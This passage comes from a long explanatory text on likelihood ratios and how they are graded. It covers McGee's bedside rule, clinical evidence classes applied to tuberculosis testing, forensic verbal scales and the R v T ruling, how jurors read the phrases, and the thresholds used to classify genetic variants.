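The rule works because probability rises almost linearly with log odds between 10% and 90%. Over that range, the natural logarithm of the odds rises by 4.4 while the probability rises by 80 points, or roughly 20 points per unit. Multiplying the natural logarithms of 2, 5 and 10 by 20 gives 14, 32 and 46 points, close to McGee's 15, 30 and 45. The relation flattens toward 0% and 100%. A small increase in log odds raises a probability p by about p(1 − p) times that increase, and this multiplier falls from 0.25 at 50% to 0.05 at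 5% and 0.01 at 1%.

Here is what a likelihood ratio of 10 does at four pre-test probabilities:

| Pre-test probability | Exact post-test probability | Exact shift, in points | McGee's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.9% | 41 | 95% |
| 20% | 71.4% | 51 | 65% |
| 5% | 34.5% | 29 | 50% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 8 | 46% |

The first two estimates are good enough for most purposes. The third is 15 points too high, and the fourth is five times the true value.

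A likelihood ratio L shifts a probability the most, by (√L − 1)/(√L + 1), when the pre-test probability is 1/(1 + √L). A ratio of 10 can therefore raise a probability by at most 52 percentage points, from 24% to 76%. Balayla (2024), in *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability*, calls 1/(1 + √L) the "prevalence threshold" of a test, below which its positive results rapidly become less trustworthy.

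McGee did not consider the failure at the extremes a disadvantage. He argued that for most clinical problems a probability below 10% or above 90% amounts to diagnostic certainty, so the doctor has no reason to order another test. That is true of many complaints, but a 5% probability of a dangerous, treatable disease is too high to rule it out. In screening, almost all healthy people start below 10%, and a doctor who adds 45 percentage points for a strong result will alarm many of them needlessly.

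Balayla describes a cruder shortcut by Medow and Lucey that has the same limits. It divides probability, rather than evidence, into five classes: very unlikely (below 10%), unlikely, uncertain, likely, and very likely (above 90%). The result of a good test moves the patient up or down one class, and patients in the lowest and highest classes don't need testing. Balayla objects that the shortcut ignores how accurate the test is. Medow and Lucey intended it for tests with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% to 90%, but even these have positive likelihood ratios from 4 to 9. If the probability of disease is 20% before testing, a positive result raises it to 50% (uncertain) with the weakest of these tests and to 69% (likely) with the strongest.

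Balayla's own proposal applies McGee's rule outside its range. It estimates the minimum pre-test probability as one fifth of the natural logarithm of the product of the likelihood ratios for the patient's symptoms. In effect, this adds McGee's shift to a starting probability of zero, so the estimate does not depend on how common the disease is. Symptoms with a combined ratio of 33 give a minimum of 70% for any disease. For a disease that affects one in 10,000 patients, Bayes' theorem gives 0.3%.

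Anyone who can manage a small fraction can avoid the approximation. *Mental Computation Using Likelihood Ratios* gives the formula

post-test probability = mi / (mi + nj),

where m is the pre-test probability in tenths, n is 10 − m, and i/j is the likelihood ratio. The letters inspired its nickname, "heart attack in New Jersey", since doctors abbreviate a heart attack to MI. For a pre-test probability of 20% and a ratio of 10, m is 2 and n is 8, so the answer is 20/28, or 71%. In hundredths the formula copes with rare diseases as well: for 1% it is 10/(10 + 99), or 9.2%.

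### Steps of half a unit

In log odds, a given likelihood ratio always adds the same amount, whatever the starting probability. Van den Ende, Bisoffi and colleagues (2007) built a teaching model on this property and reported pilot experiences with it in *Bridging the gap between clinical practice and diagnostic clinical epidemiology*. The model rounds the base-10 logarithm of each likelihood ratio to the nearest half and gives each half-unit a name.

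The scheme also avoids an inconvenience in the usual notation. Likelihood ratios in favour of a disease run from 1 up to infinity, but those against it run from 1 down to 0, so a test with a negative ratio of 0.01 excludes disease better than one with 0.1. Van den Ende, Moreira and colleagues had complained about this in a 2005 letter to the *Lancet*, *The trouble with likelihood ratios*. They proposed using confirming power, the likelihood ratio of a positive result, and excluding power, the inverse of the likelihood ratio of a negative result. Both are at least 1 for a useful test, and a higher number always means stronger evidence.

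*Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* (Decroo, Henríquez-Trujillo and colleagues, 2017) lists the classes with the bands in the second column below. The third column gives the bands that exact rounding would produce.

| Label | Published power | Exact rounding | Step in log10 odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 1 | 1 to 1.8 | 0 |
| Weak | 3 (2 to 5) | 1.8 to 5.6 | 0.5 |
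| Good | 10 (6 to 16) | 5.6 to 18 | 1 |
| Strong | 33 (17 to 57) | 18 to 56 | 1.5 |
| Very strong | 100 (58 to 200) | 56 to 178 | 2 |

A doctor adds the step when a finding confirms the disease and subtracts it when a finding excludes the disease. Each half-step equals 5 of Turing's decibans.

The numbers 3, 10, 33 and 100 are close to Jeffreys' 3.2, 10, 32 and 100, but Jeffreys used his as the boundaries between grades, while Van den Ende and colleagues used theirs as the centres of classes. Both scales have steps of half a unit on the base-10 logarithmic scale, with their boundaries offset from each other by a quarter of a unit. Ratios of 9 and 11 are therefore both "good" on the clinical scale, while Jeffreys would have called the first substantial and the second strong. Ratios of 5 and 6 fall in different clinical classes, though Jeffreys would have given them the same grade.

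Centring makes sense for classes that people intend to add. If a doctor replaced each ratio with the lower boundary of its Jeffreys grade, each replacement would understate the evidence by up to half a unit, and by a quarter of a unit on average. After four findings in the same direction, the total would be about one unit too low, which is a factor of ten. Rounding to the nearest half-unit overstates some ratios and understates others, so the errors tend to cancel.

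Rounding errors do not cancel completely. The error for one finding is at most 0.25 of a unit, which multiplies or divides the odds by up to 10^0.25, or about 1.8. For n findings, the error is at most n/4 units. If the true logarithms are spread evenly within their classes, the error has a standard deviation of 0.5/√12, or about 0.14, for one finding and 0.14√n for n separate findings. The last column below shows how far the worst error would shift the estimate for a patient whose exact probability is 50%.

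| Findings | Typical error in the odds | Worst error in the odds | Worst estimate for a true 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.4 | × 1.8 | 64% |
| 2 | × 1.6 | × 3.2 | 76% |
| 3 | × 1.8 | × 5.6 | 85% |
| 4 | × 1.9 | × 10 | 91% |

So the typical error grows slowly and is still less than a factor of 2 with three or four findings. An estimate of 66% when the correct figure is 50% is tolerable if the alternative is a guess.

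The scheme works less well for the two end classes than for the middle ones. Counting "useless" findings as nothing can only lose evidence, because power is never below 1. Five independent findings, each with a power of 1.4, add nothing to the score but together multiply the odds by 5.4. At the other end, the scheme has no step above 2, so a power of 1,000 counts the same as a power of 100. Decroo and colleagues say that a power of 1,000 or more is rare.

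### A tuberculosis case

Decroo and colleagues applied the scheme to a dispute about tuberculosis testing in Uganda. Another team had studied patients with HIV who had symptoms of tuberculosis but whose sputum showed no bacteria under the microscope. Although a newer molecular test, Xpert MTB/RIF, was available, only 18 of the 90 patients who started tuberculosis treatment had a positive Xpert result. Another 22 had a negative result, and 50 were not tested with it. This looked like poor practice, and Decroo and colleagues checked whether it was.

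The first step was to estimate the pre-test probability. Of 171 patients tested, 19 were positive. In such patients Xpert has a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 99%, so the proportion who test positive is 0.61p + 0.01(1 − p), where p is the true proportion with tuberculosis. Setting this equal to 19/171 gives a p of 17%, which corresponds to about 18 true positives, 1 false positive, 11 missed cases and 141 correct negatives.

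The treatment threshold is the probability of disease at which treating a patient and not treating are equally good choices. Let p be the probability of disease, B the benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, or equivalently when the odds of disease exceed H/B. Nobody had calculated a threshold for Uganda, so Decroo and colleagues borrowed a figure of 12% from Rwanda. At that threshold, the benefit of treating one patient with tuberculosis equals the harm of treating about seven without it. A low threshold is reasonable for a severe, contagious disease with an effective treatment.

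The average patient in the group had a probability of 17%, already above the treatment threshold of 12%. A doctor could reasonably have treated without any test, unless a negative result would bring the probability back below 12%. Xpert's excluding power is 0.99/0.39, or 2.5, which is weak, although its confirming power is 61, which is very strong. A negative result subtracts half a step from a patient's log odds, which brings the probability down to 12% if it started at about 28%. Decroo and colleagues call 28% the test-treat threshold. Above it, they argue, the doctor should treat whatever Xpert shows, so the test isn't needed for diagnosis. It may still be worth ordering to find out whether the bacteria resist rifampicin, one of the main drugs.

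By exact multiplication, the test-treat threshold is 26%. The difference affects only a few patients. A clinician using the class method would test a patient at 27% and withhold treatment if the result was negative, but a negative result would leave that patient at 12.7%, still just above the treatment threshold.

Decroo and colleagues then follow two hypothetical patients, both starting at a probability of 17%, or −0.7 in log10 odds. The ratios for chest X-rays and swollen lymph nodes come from an earlier study of people with HIV. The next table compares the class steps with the exact logarithms.

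| | Likelihood ratio | Exact log10 | Class step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A: starting odds | | −0.69 | −0.7 |
| No swollen lymph nodes | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | 4.42 | +0.65 | +0.5 |
| Positive Xpert | 61 | +1.79 | +2 |
| Total for A | | 1.63 | 1.8 |
| Probability for A | | 97.7% | 98.4% |
| Patient B: starting odds | | −0.69 | −0.7 |
| Swollen lymph nodes | 3.19 | +0.50 | +0.5 |
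| Normal chest X-ray | 0.41 | −0.39 | −0.5 |
| Negative Xpert | 0.39 | −0.40 | −0.5 |
| Total for B | | −0.98 | −1.2 |
| Probability for B | | 9.5% | 5.9% |

For Patient A, the two methods agree on a probability of about 98%, matching the published figure. For Patient B, Decroo and colleagues report about 2%, but their own steps give about 6%. Starting from −0.7, steps of +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 lead to −1.2, or odds of 0.063. Leaving out the +0.5 for swollen lymph nodes gives −1.7, or a probability of about 2%, so that omission probably explains the published number.

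The exact answer, 9.5%, is higher again. The scheme counts each of the two findings against tuberculosis as a full half-step, though each has a power of only about 2.5, near the lower end of the weak class. The rounding errors are in the same direction, so they do not cancel. All three figures are below the treatment threshold of 12%, so a doctor using any of them would not treat Patient B, but the decision looks easy at 2% and is close at 9.5%.

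### Findings that repeat each other

There is a bigger problem with Patient B, and greater precision in the ratios would not fix it. Adding steps relies on Turing's condition that the findings are independent, both among patients with the disease and among those without it. The exact rule for two findings is

ratio for both = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first.

The class table gives the likelihood ratio for the second finding on its own. In medicine, this often differs from the ratio once the first finding is known, because several findings may result from the same underlying process. A patient with extensive tuberculosis in the lungs is more likely to have an abnormal X-ray and also more likely to cough up enough bacteria for Xpert to detect. A patient with little lung disease may have a normal X-ray and a negative Xpert and still have tuberculosis.

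Xpert misses 39% of the cases in this group. Suppose, hypothetically, that it misses 60% of those with a normal X-ray and that its specificity is unchanged. A negative Xpert after a normal X-ray then has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.99, or 0.61, instead of 0.39. Patient B's probability becomes 14%, which is above the treatment threshold, so the decision reverses. The same would happen at any miss rate above about 50% in patients with a normal X-ray. The class method does not account for this, because it gives a negative Xpert the same half-step whatever the doctor already knows.

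The starting probability can cause double counting too. The 17% applies to patients who already had symptoms of tuberculosis and a negative microscope test. A doctor who starts from 17% and then adds a step for a cough counts the cough twice.

Moosapour, Raza and colleagues (2011), in *Conceptualization of category-oriented likelihood ratio*, recommend multiplying the likelihood ratios of findings that are independent, and otherwise using only the most informative one. Their example is a young woman who has pain on urinating, frequent urination and no vaginal discharge, and who is convinced she has the same urinary infection as last time. From a pre-test probability of 12%, they multiply ratios of 1.5, 1.8, 3.1 and 4 to reach 81%. They leave out the absence of vaginal irritation, which has a ratio of 2.7, because irritation and discharge go together. Including it would have raised the probability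 to 92%.

The precaution probably does not go far enough in this case. The woman recognises her infection by its symptoms, presumably pain and frequency. If so, her self-diagnosis already includes most of the information they provide. Dropping those two symptoms leaves ratios of 3.1 and 4 and a probability of just over 60%. The true probability is likely to be between 60% and 81%, because pain and frequency may still add a little. Several overlapping findings are usually stronger evidence than the best one alone, but weaker than the product of their ratios suggests.

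Combining findings more accurately requires studying them together in the same patients. Newman and Kohn's textbook chapter *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules* (2018) discusses test independence first, then how to combine results. The usual tool is logistic regression, which estimates a weight for each finding while holding the others fixed. Doctors can add these weights, which are logarithms, but they differ from the logarithms of the separate likelihood ratios. A finding that looked useful on its own may get a weight near zero once the model includes another finding that it repeats.

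### Whether the classes help doctors

*Bayesian clinical reasoning* (Moreira, Bisoffi and colleagues, 2008), a study by Van den Ende's group, tested whether clinicians judge evidence better with the five labels than with sensitivity and specificity. Fifty clinicians attending a course in tropical medicine estimated the power of various findings in both ways, then estimated post-test probabilities. The researchers included both real and dummy diseases to see whether prior knowledge made a difference. The reference answers came from Kabisa, a computer expert system.

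The next table gives the median errors in units of log10, with the range of the middle half of the answers in brackets.

| Quantity estimated | From sensitivity and specificity | From the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Positive likelihood ratio | −1.07 (−1.47 to −0.80) | −0.17 (−0.42 to +0.04) |
| Negative likelihood ratio | +0.39 (+0.08 to +0.71) | −0.18 (−0.36 to +0.03) |

When doctors estimated sensitivity and specificity, the typical positive likelihood ratio was about a twelfth of the reference value. When they chose labels, it was about two thirds, an error smaller than the scheme's rounding. Part of the reason is probably that a small error in specificity changes the positive ratio a lot, while choosing between "good" and "very strong" is less error-prone. A doctor who remembers Xpert's specificity as 95% instead of 99% gets a ratio of 12 instead of 61.

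Twenty of the fifty clinicians admitted that they could not calculate a post-test probability from sensitivity and specificity. This somewhat biases the comparison in favor of the labels, since many participants had no working alternative, but it also supports the case for a simpler method.

The labels did not make the final estimates accurate, however. With both methods, the clinicians overestimated post-test probabilities, by a median of 1.23 log10 units for real diseases and 2.03 for dummy ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the units are log odds, as in the scheme, the median error for real diseases multiplied the odds by 17, which would raise a true probability of 5% to 47%. Moreira and colleagues concluded that the labels might be useful for teaching, but that the effect of training with them still needed assessment.

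Misjudged test results can hardly explain errors that large. When the clinicians used the labels, they slightly underrated positive findings and slightly overrated negative ones, which should have made their probabilities too low. The more likely causes are their starting probabilities or the way they combined the evidence. Dividing a doctor's post-test odds by the same doctor's pre-test odds can help tell these apart, because it gives the likelihood ratio the doctor in effect applied. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, a later survey, calls this the imputed likelihood ratio. A doctor who goes from 20% to 80% after a positive result has applied a ratio of 16, even if the published ratio is 3.

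The 2007 paper already included the caveat, quoted by Balayla, that the model "gives no solution for erroneous estimations of pre-test probability". Such errors can easily outweigh the differences between classes. A doctor who estimates a pre-test probability of 30% when the correct figure is 3% overstates the odds by a factor of 14, a larger error than mistaking a useless test for a good one.

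## Verbal scales in forensic science

Forensic examiners compare traces from a crime scene, such as blood, glass or shoe marks, with samples from a suspect. They can express the strength of a match as a likelihood ratio, but few of the police officers, lawyers and jurors they report to are familiar with such ratios. Many laboratories therefore attach a phrase such as "moderate support" to each range of ratios. These scales extend to much higher ratios than Jeffreys' grades, and an English court has objected to the calculations behind them.

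### From a finding to a phrase

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, which links more than 60 laboratories, published a guideline for forensic reports, ENFSI (2015). The examiner first chooses two competing propositions, usually one from each side of the case. Suppose police find a large, fresh bloodstain where a burglar broke in, and a suspect says he has never been there. One proposition is that the blood is his, and the other is that it came from an unknown person. The examiner then estimates how probable the findings are under each proposition, ideally before seeing the results, because knowing them could bias the estimates.

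The examiner first assigns a likelihood ratio and only then chooses the phrase that matches it. ENFSI suggests two styles of wording, so an examiner can write that the findings provide "strong support" for one proposition relative to the other, or that they are "much more probable" given one than given the other. Neither wording gives the probability of the proposition itself, which also depends on the prior odds and is a matter for the court.

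The ratio depends heavily on which propositions the examiner compares. ENFSI gives the example of a man accused of a sexual assault who has the victim's DNA on his fingers and says it came from innocent contact. If the examiner compares the victim with a stranger as the source of the DNA, the ratio could be enormous. But nobody disputes that the DNA is hers, and a court could mistake the result for extremely strong evidence of assault. The useful ratio compares the probability of finding that much DNA after an assault with the probability of finding it after innocent contact, and it may be much smaller.

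### Why the classes run past a million

*Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory* (Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016) traces the verbal scale to the British forensic scientist Ian Evett, who adapted it from Jeffreys in 1987. Jeffreys' top grade began at 100, but forensic scientists need higher grades, partly because DNA evidence routinely produces much larger likelihood ratios.

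For a clean stain from one person, the profile is almost certain to match if the suspect left it. If someone else did, the probability of a match is the proportion of people who share the profile. The likelihood ratio is therefore the inverse of that proportion. Laboratories compare DNA at many separate sites and multiply the proportions. If one unrelated person in ten shared the suspect's type at each of ten independent sites, the ratio would be ten billion. Ratios for glass, fibres and paint rarely exceed 10,000, according to Marquis and colleagues.

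Low prior odds are another reason to want large ratios. In Good's example of a crime in London, the suspect was probably innocent even with a ratio of a million.

Even so, the highest verbal category can cover numbers of very different sizes. Marquis and colleagues compare this to calling someone "very rich", which adds nothing once we know that the person is a billionaire and does not distinguish a billionaire from a millionaire. They want the number, or at least its order of magnitude, to appear beside the phrase.

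### The scales side by side

The Association of Forensic Science Providers, which represents laboratories in the UK and Ireland, published its standard in 2009. ENFSI used the same cut-offs and nearly the same labels in 2015, though it offered them only as an illustration. Marquis and colleagues devised a shorter scale for their institute at the University of Lausanne. In the United States, a working group on DNA analysis that advises the FBI replaced its earlier recommendations in April 2025 (SWGDAM 2025). The newest scale is in the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic Science Activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales. It covers ratios that rest on limited data.

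| Likelihood ratio | UK and Irish providers, ENFSI | Lausanne | SWGDAM | Regulator, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | weak (or limited) | weak or limited | limited | no more probable |
| 3 to 10 | weak (or limited) | weak or limited | limited | slightly more probable |
| 10 to 100 | moderate | moderate | limited | more probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | moderately strong | strong | moderate | much more probable |
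| 1,000 to 10,000 | strong | very strong | moderate | very much more probable |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | very strong | extremely strong | strong | no class |
| above 1,000,000 | extremely strong | extremely strong | very strong | no class |

"Strong" means a ratio of 100 to 1,000 on the Lausanne scale, 1,000 to 10,000 on the ENFSI scale, and 10,000 to a million on SWGDAM's. A sample footwear report in ENFSI (2016), a primer for lawyers, uses "strongly support" for a ratio of about 2,000, which would be very strong on the Lausanne scale and moderate on SWGDAM's. The ratio of 386 from Haldane's primroses was decisive for Jeffreys but would also be moderate on SWGDAM's scale.

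The "more probable" phrases conflict too. ENFSI's alternative wording runs from "slightly more probable" through "more", "appreciably more", "much more" and "far more" to "exceedingly more probable". "Much more probable" means a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to 10,000 in the European guideline but 100 to 1,000 in the English one. A lawyer who reads reports from both systems would need to know which scale each examiner used.

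The bodies also disagree about ratios near 1. On the Regulator's scale, ratios from about 1 to 3 fall in the lowest class, for findings that do not help the court. SWGDAM forbids any such "uninformative zone" beyond ratios of approximately 1, because small ratios are still evidence. SWGDAM has the better argument when several results bear on the same question, since small ratios can multiply into a large one, as the "useless" findings in the clinical scheme can.

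SWGDAM, unusually, gives a partial reason for its cut-offs. People whose DNA is absent from a sample sometimes get a likelihood ratio above 1 by chance. The group chose its classes partly because most of these ratios fall under "limited support" and almost none are expected under "very strong". It cites Turing's rule that at most one non-contributor in x will reach a ratio of x or more, so at most one in 100 should get a ratio above the limited class, and at most one in a million should reach the top class.

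Large numbers of comparisons can still produce high ratios by chance. In SWGDAM's example of a 5-to-1 DNA mixture, the highest ratio among 10,000 simulated non-contributors was 85. Among a million, it was 270,000, which is "strong support" on the scale even though the simulated person did not contribute to the mixture. This is consistent with the rule, which allows up to four such results in a million. SWGDAM excludes database searches from its guidelines.

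ENFSI wants each laboratory to use a single scale for every kind of evidence, so that a ratio of 1,000 for glass gets the same label as a ratio of 1,000 for DNA. The Regulator recommends a core scale but allows particular disciplines to adopt their own. A single scale makes reports easier to compare, but it leaves disciplines such as glass analysis with top classes they almost never use.

### R v T

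In October 2010 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales overturned a murder conviction that rested partly on shoe marks. An expert from the Forensic Science Service, then the main forensic laboratory in England, had told the jury that there was "a moderate degree of scientific support" for the view that the defendant's Nike trainers had made the marks. *Forensic Science Evidence in Question* (Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs how he reached that phrase.

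The expert assumed that the defendant's shoes would certainly produce the sole pattern found at the scene. About 20% of the shoes that the laboratory had examined from 2005 to 2007 had the same pattern, so he gave the pattern a likelihood ratio of 1/0.2, or 5. He gave the size a ratio of about 10 and the wear a ratio of 2, since roughly half of such shoes would show similar wear. He gave damage to the soles a ratio of 1. The product was about 100, at the boundary between "moderate" and "moderately strong" on the laboratory's scale. If he had put the share of shoes with similar wear at 45% instead of 50%, the product would have been about 111 and the label would have been "moderately strong".

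The ratio for damage may have been too high. According to the Open University, which teaches the case, the marks seemed to show damage that did not correspond to the defendant's trainers. That would be evidence in his favour, with a ratio below 1. A ratio of 0.5 would have halved the total to 50, which is still moderate, and a ratio below 0.1 would have reduced the evidence to weak.

None of this arithmetic appeared in the expert's report or his testimony. Under cross-examination he quoted different figures, saying that Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with that sole from 1996 to 2006, about 3% of them in the defendant's size, and that shops had sold some 300 million pairs of sports shoes in the previous seven years. By those figures, roughly one pair in 12,700 has both the pattern and the size. Multiplying by the ratio of 2 for wear gives about 25,000, or "very strong support". The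 calculation is crude because the periods differ, but using these figures moves the evidence up three classes. The court was worried that the jury had relied on the sales figures.

The judges held that it was "simply wrong in principle" for an expert to hide how they reached a conclusion. They also objected that the laboratory's database held only 8,122 shoes, while some 42 million pairs were sold every year. They ruled that footwear examiners should not use likelihood ratios, and suggested that nobody should outside DNA and perhaps other fields with firm statistics. Examiners could say that a shoe "could have made" the mark, which the court thought more precise than "moderate support". They could also give an opinion that went further, based on experience, but according to the case summary *T, Regina v*, they should not call such an opinion "scientific".

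Forensic scientists, statisticians and lawyers signed a position statement in response. In *Evidence evaluation* (2011), a group of forensic scientists expanded on it, fearing that the judgment would be read as a rejection of logical reasoning about evidence. Redmayne and his co-authors accepted the demand for openness but made three main objections to the rest:

- "Could have made" is less informative than "moderate support", since it is true of every shoe with the right sole, and jurors may take it to mean "probably made".
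- Without numbers, one cautious expert's "moderate" could equal another's "very strong", and an opposing expert would have less to check.
- Data should be good enough for the conclusion drawn from them, and "moderate support" was a restrained conclusion.

The size of the database was not the main problem. If 20% of 8,122 shoes have a pattern, sampling error puts the true share in that population between about 19% and 21%, and the likelihood ratio between 4.8 and 5.2. The harder question is whether these were the right shoes to count. Redmayne and his co-authors argue that shoes taken from suspects resemble those that leave marks at crime scenes better than national sales do. In this case, using the suspects' shoes also favoured the defence.

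The expert's critics also had a point. Professor Jamieson of the Forensic Institute, who reviewed the expert's papers after the trial, did not dispute the opinion itself but thought the field could support only "a very rough approximation" to its strength. That is a reason for using wide classes and showing the workings, but a poor reason for keeping the words and discarding the numbers, because the words then have no agreed meaning.

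English courts nevertheless moved in that direction. Five months later, the Court of Appeal considered a burglary case in which an expert had called footwear evidence "moderately strong". According to the blog post *Going South with Shoeprint Testimony* (2012), the ruling allows the verbal equivalent of an uncertain ratio, provided the expert avoids the word "scientific". In *R v Dlugosz, R v Pickering & R v MDS* (2013), the Court of Appeal quoted an earlier ruling that the usual "sliding scale" of expressions had no numerical basis.

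The Regulator's 2026 guidance is a compromise that favors a calculated ratio where good data exist, and an order of magnitude with a phrase where data are limited. An expert relying on experience alone gives only the phrase, explains the basis for it, and warns that other experts may differ. The guidance also forbids anyone to convert the phrase into a number. "Much more probable" can therefore mean a ratio in the hundreds in one report and have no numerical meaning in another.

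Experience can be a poor guide to how common a feature is. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which handwriting examiners estimated the frequency of particular features and were wrong by 20 percentage points on average. If an examiner thinks a feature occurs in 25% of people's writing when the true figure is 5%, the likelihood ratio will be 4 instead of 20, and the support will be rated weak instead of moderate.

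### How lay readers take the words

Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, tested whether people change their minds by as much as the evidence warrants. In two experiments, with about 500 and 400 participants, students and online recruits read a summary of a theft trial that included expert testimony. The researchers varied the strength of the testimony and whether the expert used words or numbers. *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, an article from the US National Association of Science Writers, gives the ratios as 4.5, 450 and 495,000, with the corresponding labels "weak or limited", "moderately strong" and "very strong".

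Words and numbers changed people's beliefs by broadly similar amounts, and both changed them much less than Bayes' theorem requires. A juror who starts at even odds should reach a probability of 82% after a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and 99.8% after a ratio of 450. A juror who stops at 90% after hearing "450 times more likely" has in effect applied a ratio of 9, which is only weak evidence. The imputed likelihood ratio for doctors is calculated the same way.

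Some of that caution may be reasonable. As ENFSI notes, a DNA match probability leaves out the chance of a laboratory mistake. A juror who discounts a huge ratio for this reason understands the evidence better than one who accepts it in full. If one comparison in 1,000 produced a false match through contamination or mislabelling, the true ratio could not be much above 1,000, even if only one person in 23 billion had the profile.

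Participants who heard that the findings weakly supported guilt tended to become less confident that the defendant was guilty, which the discount cannot explain. Martire and colleagues called this the weak evidence effect. It was clearest when the expert used words and appeared only when the evidence pointed towards guilt.

Their results fit the explanation that jurors expect the prosecution to bring good evidence, so "weak support" disappoints them and they count it for the defence. This is partly reasonable, since a guilty person might well have left more traces, but the examiner should already have allowed for missing traces in the likelihood ratio. ENFSI gives the example of a jacket that should have shed many fibres on a victim, where the examiner found only two. If that shortage makes the findings less probable under the prosecution's account, it lowers the ratio, possibly below 1.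 A juror who then marks down a ratio of 4.5 for the same reason counts the shortage twice.

Numbers seem to offer some protection against the weak evidence effect. In 2014 members of the same team gave about 400 people a burglary case with weak or strong expert evidence, presented as a number, a phrase, a table or a graphic. People who saw the number formed beliefs closest to those the expert intended and were the least prone to the effect. In the medical study described earlier, clinicians judged the power of findings better with labels, but they were recalling the strength of familiar tests, not interpreting someone else's judgement as the jurors were.

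Other studies found that readers attach their own meanings to the words. Marquis and colleagues report an experiment by Martire and Watkins in which readers' interpretations matched the scale's assigned range only for the lowest class, "weak or limited". In another, psychology students understood the terms of the American Board of Forensic Odontology, which deals with dental evidence, in the opposite way from the one intended. Lawyers in a Dutch study disagreed about how strong the terms were even when they could see the whole scale. People do tend to rank the phrases in roughly the right order, but they can do that without understanding what each one means.

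Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers that presented numerical likelihood ratios to participants and concluded that the research does not yet show which format works best. None of the papers tested phrases of the form "much more probable if A were true than if B were true", which make up the Regulator's entire new scale. The experiments that tested verbal expressions used statements of support instead.

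Guideline writers have responded to the weak evidence effect mainly by changing the wording. SWGDAM prefers "limited" to "weak" but concedes that this may not be enough. The phrase in Martire's research already contained both words. SWGDAM also tells analysts to explain that limited support for one proposition is not support for the other, and never to give a label without its number. Marquis and colleagues recommend two sentences, the first stating which proposition the findings support and the second describing that support as weak or limited.

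There is less agreement about whether a report should show the whole scale. The UK and Irish standard, SWGDAM and the Regulator favour showing it, because it lets a reader see where a phrase ranks. Marquis and colleagues advise against doing so if the report gives a number. They think the full list makes evidence in a low class look useless, when its value depends on the rest of the case.

One suggestion is to include an appendix that applies the likelihood ratio to several starting probabilities. The example is a disputed signature, where the findings are ten times more probable if an unknown person signed than if Mr Jones did. If the court thought there was a 10% chance that someone else signed, this "weak" evidence raises that chance to 53%.

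## Evidence classes for genetic variants, worked back from a target probability

Jeffreys, the evidence-based doctors and the forensic laboratories graded the likelihood ratio and left readers to work out the probability. Geneticists have gone the other way. They chose the probability they wanted before accepting a claim, assumed a prior, and calculated how much evidence would close the gap. Rearranging the odds rule gives

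required likelihood ratio = target odds / prior odds.

### The linkage score of 3

Two genes are linked when they lie so close together on a chromosome that a parent usually passes them on together. Geneticists measure the evidence for linkage with the lod score, the base-10 logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The ratio compares the probability of the data under a chosen recombination fraction (the share of offspring with a new combination of the parental genes) with their probability under a fraction of one half, which is the value for unlinked genes. Suppose none of ten children shows a new combination. This outcome is practically certain if the genes sit side by side and has a probability of 1/1,024 if they are unlinked, so the likelihood ratio is about 1,024 and the lod score is 3.01.

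In 1955 the American geneticist Newton Morton proposed that investigators keep adding families until the score reached 3, which establishes linkage, or fell to −2, which rules it out. The upper threshold is high because linkage is improbable beforehand. In the usual textbook argument, the odds are about 50 to 1 against two randomly chosen human genes being close enough for a family study to detect linkage. A target probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the required likelihood ratio is 19 × 50, or 950. A score of 3 corresponds to a ratio of 1,000, which gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of linkage. A ratio of 20, which is strong on most scales for Bayes factors, would leave the probability of linkage at 29%.

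Geneticists usually report the highest lod score over all recombination fractions. This is the logarithm of a generalised likelihood ratio, which is larger than the Bayes factor. Haldane's primrose data have a maximum lod score of 3.5, or a ratio of about 3,100, but their Bayes factor is 386, which has a logarithm of only 2.6. At prior odds of 50 to 1 against linkage, the ratio gives a probability of 98% and the Bayes factor gives 89%.

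### The 2015 rules for gene variants

Laboratories that read patients' genes find variants, places where the DNA differs from the usual sequence, and must judge whether each one causes disease. Most American laboratories follow *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants* (Richards, Aziz and colleagues, 2015), published by the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) together with a second professional body, the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP). The guideline has five classes: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign.

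The guideline lists 28 criteria and gives each a strength. A variant that destroys a gene's product counts as very strong evidence of pathogenicity if losing that product is a known cause of the disease. A variant that neither biological parent carries, in a patient with no family history, is strong evidence. Absence from population databases is moderate evidence, and agreement among computer predictions is supporting evidence. Criteria against pathogenicity are strong or supporting, except that a frequency above 5% in the population is enough by itself to call a variant benign.

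A set of rules then combines the criteria. For example, a variant is classed as likely pathogenic if it meets one strong and one moderate criterion, or three moderate ones.

Richards and colleagues defined "likely" as more than 90% certainty, which they called a "common, albeit arbitrary, definition". A cancer guideline had used 95%, but Richards and colleagues thought doctors and patients would tolerate a slightly higher chance of error. According to *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?* (2019), the committee also thought 90% was high enough that doctors could act on it and laboratories would not often have to withdraw the label.

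Most respondents at a workshop on the draft wanted a points system. The committee refused, because points would imply a numerical understanding of each criterion that the science could not yet support.

### From rules to ratios

In 2018, Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues asked in *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework* how much weight each strength of evidence would need for the rules to make sense. The committee that wrote the rules had not considered Bayes' theorem when doing so.

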